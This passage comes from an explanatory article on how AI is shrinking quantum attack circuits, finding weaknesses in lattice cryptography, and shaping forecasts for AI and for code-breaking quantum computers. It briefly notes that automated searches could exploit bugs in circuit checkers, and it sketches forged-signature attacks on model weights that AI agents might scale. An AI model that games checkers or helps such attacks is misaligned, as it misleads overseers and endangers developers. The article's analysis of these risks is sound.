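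Google had published a detailed design for another DQI decoder, which handles Reed-Solomon codes. Compared with this stronger reference, Claude cut the number of gates 12-fold by switching to a different classical decoding method. It also reduced the reserve of temporary qubits from 665, enough for the worst case, to 19. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that the smaller reserve causes the circuit to fail on about one input in 10,000. The researchers measured this failure rate in 403 million simulated runs and consider it acceptable for the task.

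For elliptic curves, Anthropic advertised 17 times fewer gates in exchange for 12% more qubits. That compares Claude's design with the published circuit that used the fewest qubits. Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán*, an article in a Vietnamese newspaper, also gives figures for a circuit by Schrottenloher. Multiplying the columns gives the score that the study itself used:

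| Circuit for adding two points | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 58 billion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

By this measure, Schrottenloher's circuit is better than Claude's. The best entry in the ECDSA.Fail contest is better still, with a score less than half that of Google's circuit. Claude's design is useful mainly for a machine that is short of qubits.

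### Why circuits suit AI so well

An AI agent can improve a circuit thousands of times only if a computer can check each attempt. Checking becomes impractical for most quantum circuits above about 40 qubits. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subroutines that use the most resources are often an exception. These circuits turn an ordinary string of bits into another such string, possibly with a change in the phase of its amplitude. A classical program can follow one input string through the circuit by storing a single bit for each qubit. Google's software simulates 60 billion instructions per second this way on one processor core.

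Random tests then limit how often the circuit can fail. If it failed on at least 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 10,240 tests in a row would be at most

0.99^10,240 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

The tests can't rule out much rarer failures, such as one in ten billion, so researchers have to limit their rate mathematically. The testing software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits deliberately exploited some in Google's checker, and an automated search for better scores could exploit similar ones by accident. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) therefore tests each checker on deliberately broken solutions, a solved case and published results before the search begins.

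Google has started a public competition with $150,000 in prizes to improve circuits for fusion simulation, chemistry and DQI. Its own AI agents have already found significant improvements over the published designs, which suggests more remain to be found.

### Did AI lower the estimates for breaking encryption?

AI had some part in Cain and colleagues' neutral-atom estimate of about 10,000 qubits. In their review, Tomašev and colleagues list the paper among those that used AI agents to discover efficient error-correcting codes. This is probably AI's most important contribution to the estimates so far, because the compact codes make the machine so small. But the agents could have done anything from writing search software to proposing the codes, so the listing doesn't show that people couldn't have found the codes without AI.

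There is less evidence that AI contributed to Google's March 2026 elliptic-curve estimate. Khattar and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the estimate, say it used the fast method of checking circuits described above, but they don't say that AI designed the circuits. They do credit AI agents with later improvements in the ECDSA.Fail contest, where over 100 participants, most without a background in quantum computing, cut the number of Toffoli gates by about half.

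AI has since produced a shorter circuit for RSA-2048 as well. Gidney's 2025 design processes about 20,000 small primes one at a time and looks up a table for each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a language model to redesign the calculation so that up to 24 primes share each lookup. One of their circuits needs 978 million Toffoli gates (1.001 billion by a stricter count) and 2,433 logical qubits, compared with 6.4 billion gates and 1,435 qubits for Gidney's. The attack would finish much sooner, but the machine would probably have to be larger. Their smallest circuit uses 1,306 logical qubits, only 1% fewer than Gidney's smallest.

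Li and colleagues compare these results with concurrent work by Sharma and Lau, who shared lookups among up to eight primes and also made some of the other steps more efficient. Sharma and Lau's whole design reduced the product of qubits and gates by 42%, compared with 70% for Li and colleagues. A separate project with a similar approach therefore achieved more than half of the improvement.

### Finding algorithms and proving theorems

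These circuits reduce the resources that known quantum algorithms need, often by adapting a classical method that nobody had managed to make reversible. None of them provides a new quantum speedup of the kind that Shor and Grover discovered. Tomašev and colleagues hope that AI with broad scientific knowledge will also match existing quantum algorithms to practical problems, which has been difficult because few people know both well.

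AI is already contributing to quantum computing theory. According to the methods statement of *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (2026), GPT-6 Sol was the first to point out a central idea of the paper, a link between the limit of a quantum decoder and a known problem about recovering information sent through a branching tree. The work needed no experiments, only proofs and simulations, which the researchers then developed using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and checked in full themselves.

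Better theory doesn't always favour quantum computers. That paper argues against an exponential advantage for DQI with one class of decoders, only weeks after Claude had greatly reduced the resources that other DQI decoders need. AI also helps classical computers compete. Lupa.cz reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt an established factoring program to GPUs, then factored an 896-bit RSA number in about ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs. This beat the 829-bit classical record from 2020, though 2,048-bit numbers are still far out of reach.

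### The work that AI hasn't shortened

A computer can test a new circuit in seconds, but testing a new quantum processor takes much longer. Engineers have to fabricate a superconducting chip, cool it to near absolute zero and measure it before they know whether it is better than the last one. Ion and atom machines need new traps, lasers and control electronics. An AI model could generate a thousand chip designs a day, but that would barely help a laboratory that can make and test only a few each year.

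Suppose a quarter of the time it takes to develop a new quantum computer goes into work AI can do. Even if AI did this work instantly, the project would still take three-quarters as long. The real share is unknown, but it is probably lower for companies that have to build new factories than for those still choosing a design.

Dolev Bluvstein, who led an experiment on a fault-tolerant neutral-atom design, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that "a lot of technical challenges" remain before anyone can build a computer with millions of qubits. Lasers are one of them. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* notes that newer neutral-atom machines may need more lasers, controlled more precisely, and that few experts can repair them. Claude's controller could free some of those experts for other work. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical and spatial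 reasoning is imperfect, which will matter more in designing or repairing equipment.

AI might eventually help with fabrication too. Superconducting qubits have tiny defects whose origin physicists still debate, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use better models of the materials to learn how to avoid them. In November 2026, a Harvard-led team that includes MIT, Cornell, three national laboratories and several technology companies won $12 million in US federal money to advance quantum computing with AI (Sweet (2026), in *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI*). But there is no example yet of AI shortening the time between generations of quantum processors.

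### A smaller target

Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) argues that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner because useful programs will need fewer resources. This is the strongest argument that AI could shorten the timeline, since engineers can build a useful machine earlier if it can be smaller. How much earlier depends on whether AI reduces the number of qubits or the number of gates that programs need.

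Using fewer gates mostly shortens the calculation. If a circuit runs for half as long, each logical qubit can have twice the error rate. On Willow, the measured error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each step up in code distance, so doubling the allowed error rate lets the distance drop by about one step, for example from 51 to 49. Each logical qubit then needs about 4,800 physical qubits instead of 5,200, only 8% fewer. The ECDSA.Fail contest mostly reduced the number of gates, so it made the required machine only slightly smaller.

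Better codes and circuits that use fewer logical qubits directly reduce the size of the machine needed. Claude's Hermitian-code decoder is the most dramatic example, but it still needs 2,395 logical qubits, about 12 times as many as IBM plans for Starling in 2029. Compact codes like those in the neutral-atom design could save far more physical qubits across many applications, if they work as well on real hardware as in simulations.

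## How would a quantum breakthrough change AI and cryptographic forecasts?

A breakthrough in quantum computing could move forecasts for breaking encryption by years, but it would probably move forecasts for AI by months at most. AI's classical inputs are growing so quickly that even a large one-off gain would soon be small by comparison. If a code-breaking quantum computer arrived early, that might still be evidence of fast AI progress, because AI may be the reason. AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography that can be exploited without a quantum computer.

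### What AI forecasts are built from

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes one of the most detailed models of AI progress. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), tracks effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by software efficiency. A company can raise effective compute tenfold by using ten times as much computation, or by finding methods that need a tenth as much for the same result.

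The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. To estimate when one will exist, the group originally extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) therefore also uses AI companies' revenue and the speedup that programmers get from AI.

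A simplified version of the speedup method shows how such a forecast works. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. He also estimates that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

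That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. Starting instead from a 4% speedup, which Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound for today, gives the spring of 2030.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) needs only more computation and better algorithms. Its predicted date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Epoch's GATE model estimates how much training computation would match the human brain, then adds AI's own contribution to software and hardware research.

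None of these models includes quantum hardware as an input, but the forecasters haven't necessarily ruled it out, because a quantum computer that sped up training would count as more effective compute.

| Forecast | As of | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
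| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | December 2025 | Automated coder | Median mid-2032, since moved earlier |
| METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Epoch's GATE, median settings | December 2025 | AGI | 2034 |
| Survey of AI academics | 2023 | AGI, under two definitions | Median 2047 or 2116 |

The survey's dates for "AGI" differed by 69 years depending on which of two definitions was used. Forecasts for a code-breaking quantum computer also use different milestones. Metaculus gives March 2035 for factoring any of the RSA challenge numbers, and Gershteyn and Alber's median for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve is 2046. The AI Futures dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

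Even allowing for this, most of the AI dates come before most of the quantum ones, and a quantum computer just large enough to break encryption would be far too small to train a frontier model. Quantum computers could therefore affect these AI milestones mainly if AI takes much longer than expected. That possibility isn't negligible, since in December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2085 or never.

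### What a tenfold quantum gain would be worth

Suppose somebody invents a quantum training method that does the work of ten times as many GPUs. Suppose also that the computation used in training grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. The invention then saves

log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years,

or about 10 months. Without it, developers would reach the same point 10 months later.

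At the growth rates above, a tenfold increase in training computation is worth about 13 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. This estimate relies on the AI Futures model, which assumes that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points and that the index is rising by 15 points a year. Thirteen points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out 10 months later. That is a big improvement, but AI developers recently achieved it without quantum computers.

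The estimate assumes that the method speeds up all of training. If it speeds up only half of the work, the other half takes as long as before, so the run takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time. The overall speedup is then a factor of 1.8, which is worth less than three months.

Nobody has found such a method, so forecasters also have to multiply the time saved by the probability that somebody will. The known quantum training methods lose their advantage once one counts the whole procedure. A forecaster who sees a 2% chance of a tenfold gain arriving in time to matter should bring the average date forward by 2% of 10 months, or about six days. A 10% chance would bring it forward by one month. The median date would barely move, because there is a large chance of no effect and only a small chance of a substantial one.

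The gain is worth more if the growth of training computation stops. With only software efficiency improving, at threefold a year, a factor of ten saves

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A one-off gain from quantum computers wouldn't restart growth in this situation, even though this is when people expect them to rescue AI. Once developers had used the gain, progress would depend on software again. To replace the lost growth, quantum computers would have to become five times more useful for training every year.

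The calculation underestimates the effect of quantum computing in one respect. AI companies use a lot of computation for experiments, and in the AI Futures model, a shortage of computation slows research. If the quantum method also cut the computation needed for experiments tenfold, software would improve faster too, and the total time saved could exceed 10 months.

### Evidence without cause

A quantum computer can change what people should believe about AI even if it does nothing for AI. Consider an example in which all the numbers are invented. The probability of fast AI progress is 30%. If AI progress is fast, there is a 40% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by a certain date, because AI helps to develop it. Otherwise the chance is 15%. Out of 1,000 possible futures,

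- 300 have fast AI progress, and 120 of these have the machine;
- 700 have slower AI progress, and 105 of these have the machine.

The machine exists in 225 of the 1,000 futures, and AI progress is fast in 120 of those 225. Seeing the machine should therefore raise the probability of fast AI progress from 30% to 120/225, or about 53%. If the date passes without a machine, the probability falls to 180/775, or about 23%.

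Quantum hardware adds nothing to AI in any of these futures. The machine is evidence of fast AI progress only because such progress makes the machine more likely. If a government built it with a huge budget and no help from AI, the probability of fast AI progress should stay close to 30%.

The size of the update depends on the difference between the 40% and the 15%. A smaller difference may be more realistic, because AI has so far greatly shortened some quantum programs, but nobody has shown that it shortens the time needed to build a better processor. With chances of 25% and 20%, seeing the machine would raise the probability of fast AI progress only to 35%.

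Usually, there are also better ways to find out how fast AI is progressing. In 2035, people could look at what AI systems do, and a quantum computer would then add little evidence. The inference would be most useful if the best AI systems were secret. It is probably more useful to infer quantum progress from AI progress, since AI progress can be observed before the quantum computer exists. In the example, learning that AI progress is fast raises the chance of the machine from 22.5% to 40%.

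### Which breakthrough moves which forecast?

A smaller attack circuit can change the cryptographic forecast as soon as someone publishes it, without any new hardware. Gershteyn and Alber assume that qubit counts double every 1 to 2.5 years. At that rate, cutting the number of qubits needed to a tenth would save 3.3 doublings, or about three to eight years. The same factor of ten saved only 10 months in the AI calculation, because effective compute grows much faster than qubit counts.

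That saving applies only to the wait for enough qubits, and a smaller circuit might not shorten the engineering work that follows by much. AI forecasts shouldn't change unless AI helped find the circuit, and even then the circuit would only be further evidence of AI's mathematical ability.

Better physical qubits would bring forward attacks on RSA and elliptic curves, as well as useful simulations in chemistry and physics. AI would gain some scientific training data. Spiropulu and Neven also expect access to quantum computers to give AI extremely precise sensing and better coordination among agents. These abilities could be valuable, but an automated coder doesn't need them, so the forecast date for one should stay about the same.

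A new quantum learning algorithm would change the AI forecast directly, but only for the years after a large enough quantum computer could exist. It might affect encryption sooner. Companies that expected to sell quantum training would have a reason to invest far more in large quantum computers, which could also run Shor's algorithm. This is an inference about investors, not something that has happened. If someone then dequantized the learning algorithm, AI developers could run the classical version on their existing GPUs immediately. That would change the AI forecast much more than the quantum version would have, and it would remove the commercial reason for building the quantum computers.

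A secret code-breaking machine would make public forecasts wrong without changing them. Outsiders would have only indirect evidence, which proved misleading in late 2026. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic's AI had broken an important encryption algorithm. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk wrote he had heard "from a few people" that a leading AI lab had cracked 2048-bit RSA.

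NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that researchers had learned of a real result after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, but it was much narrower than breaking RSA-2048, which no one had done. The rumours were therefore reasonable evidence that something had happened, but a very poor guide to what it was.

Official warnings are hard to interpret too. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that in December, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. This warning shouldn't change anyone's forecast much, because the published attack estimates and the years that migration takes are reason enough for it, even if the agency knows of no secret machine.

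### AI attacks that need no quantum computer

The best-documented case of AI finding a serious weakness in a cryptographic design involves HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition. HAWK is based on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The secret key consists of short steps between the grid's points, and the public key describes the grid in a way that hides those steps.

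In 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved that an attacker who found a certain extra symmetry in the grid could halve the size of the problem. Nobody knew of such a symmetry in HAWK until Claude Mythos Preview found one, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced in July 2026. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Two copies of the model did the decisive work together, when one found a way to use an idea that the other had dismissed as infeasible.

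*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the number of basic operations needed to attack HAWK-512, a version proposed for real use, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is about four trillion times fewer, but the attack is still impractical. Against HAWK-256, a smaller challenge version, the attack recovered two working keys in a few hours on one server. Doubling the key size would restore most of the lost security but undermine HAWK's main attraction, its small, fast signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

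GPT-5.6 had separately produced a weaker attack on HAWK by another method, so more than one company's models have this ability. There are other documented cases from 2026. Ciphers such as AES scramble data in repeated rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds.

| Target | What the AI-assisted attack did | Why deployed systems are safe from it |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Ran 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, on paper | Needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, and full AES has three more rounds |
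| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Recovered a key in under an hour on a desktop computer | Doesn't work on the full cipher |
| SpoC, full version | Recovered a key with two queries | SpoC never became a standard |
| A McEliece challenge key | Recovered the key in about six minutes on a laptop | Works only for unusual settings |

The SpoC attack comes from *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models. Notably, it defeats a complete design instead of a weakened one. The McEliece result comes from Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). McEliece is another type of post-quantum encryption, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had offered prizes for breaking deliberately weak keys. When the contest ended in 2024, the hardest key broken had a difficulty rating of 83. Saarinen used AI to develop a method that broke one rated 252. However, the rating measures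 only how long a crude search would take, and the method doesn't work on McEliece keys that follow the standard.

All these attacks run on classical hardware, so they don't change when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive. But a forecast for quantum computers is no longer enough to predict how long encryption will stay safe. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, argues that public-key schemes are more exposed than ciphers such as AES. A public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and relatively few people have searched these structures for other shortcuts. Ciphers are deliberately designed without such neat structure. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) thinks the most significant part of the AES result may be that Mythos found nothing stronger.

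AI is also useful for showing that an attack doesn't work. In June 2026, researchers proposed an attack on HAWK whose running time would grow only polynomially with key size, which would have been much more serious than Anthropic's attack. It relied on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen built the attack with AI models in two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts, and found that one assumption failed. The researchers expected the number of attempts to grow roughly as the cube of the problem's dimension, or about eightfold when the dimension doubled. In Saarinen's tests, a closely related quantity rose about 360-fold.

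An attack is harder to check when nobody can run it. Mythos took a week to develop the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. Forecasters should therefore give much more weight to an attack that recovers real keys than to a new claim about running time, especially in the first few days.

### A weakness in the replacement

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published the result behind the Thanksgiving rumours. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards organisations are now adopting to protect against quantum computers.

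Both schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster. The attack exploits the same patterns. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. That matters only for sufficiently large keys. As an invented illustration, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). The exponents are then:

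| Key size, n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 128 | 729 |
| 16,384 | 4,096 | 2,744 |

At the smaller size, the new attack is hopelessly slower. At the larger size it is faster, but both are impossible.

The real attack is in a similar position. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, finds that the attack would take vastly more computation than existing, already impractical attacks on the standards. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that it would matter only if there were quantum computers larger than the Earth.

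The finding should therefore make forecasts of when ML-KEM will be broken less certain, but not much earlier. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic called it "a limited signal" that structured lattices may have further weaknesses, and lowered its long-term confidence in these lattices. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break keys of the size people use.

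More reassuringly, Anthropic reported no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers fewer patterns to exploit. Its other papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. But experts may need time to confirm all this. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits pointed out that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they require don't exist, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

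RSA and elliptic curves still need to be replaced, since a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources. CIRG recommends continuing the migration, choosing the strongest version of each standard that an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics.

Web browsers already do this with ML-KEM and an elliptic curve. But a code-breaking quantum computer and a practical attack on ML-KEM are not independent events, because fast AI progress could make both more likely. Take the invented probabilities from the earlier example, and add a 10% chance that someone finds a practical attack on ML-KEM if AI progress is fast and 2% if it isn't. The chance of both is

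0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.02 ≈ 1.4%.

If the two were independent, multiplying their overall chances, 22.5% and 4.4%, would give 1.0%. Combining the schemes helps a great deal either way, but the protection is somewhat weaker than it looks if one technology can speed up attacks on both.

### If both arrive together

No code-breaking quantum computer exists yet, so nobody has combined one with advanced AI in an attack. Forecasters have to infer the likely effects from what each technology can do.

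If a developer sends a frontier model's weights between data centres over a connection protected only by elliptic-curve cryptography, an attacker could record them today and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up only a terabyte, which is easy to store. But models become obsolete quickly. Epoch estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, which suggests that a model recorded in 2026 would be almost worthless to a competitor in 2035. Private conversations with users, or unpublished research methods, could stay valuable for much longer. Fast AI progress might bring the quantum computer forward, but it would also make the stolen model obsolete sooner.

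Forged signatures could expose current models instead of old ones. An attacker who could forge a developer's signature might install a fake update on the servers that hold the latest weights, then copy or alter those weights. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* calls the general problem "trust now, forge later". Replacing the signatures before a quantum computer can forge them would prevent it completely.

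How much AI would help such an attacker depends on the speed of the quantum computer. With a slow neutral-atom machine, the attacker could break only one or two carefully chosen keys a year. A small human team could then write a malicious program for each forged signature and find a way to deliver it to machines that trust the key. If a superconducting machine broke thousands of keys a year, people couldn't do this work for every target, but AI agents might.

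The same agents could help defenders replace their cryptography. Saarinen and three doctoral students used AI to write two independent implementations of each of three new post-quantum schemes. Each scheme took one to two weeks, and Saarinen estimates it would have taken five times as long without AI. That is one expert's estimate for new research software, but most migration work involves finding old cryptography in undocumented systems, persuading suppliers to change their products, and testing everything without interrupting the service.

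Suppose a migration takes six years, and programming and testing account for a quarter of this, or 18 months. If AI makes that part five times faster, it takes less than four months, and the whole migration takes 4.8 years. That would protect data from an additional year of exposure. To cut the migration to two years, AI would have to speed up most of the other work as well.

Organisations may also have to change their cryptography more than once if AI keeps finding weaknesses like the one in HAWK. A company that can switch algorithms in weeks could treat such a discovery as routine maintenance. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, changes take years partly because applications and devices often come with their own cryptography, so each needs a separate update. AI agents may be well suited to making thousands of these small software changes,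 but they can't help with devices whose keys are in permanent memory.
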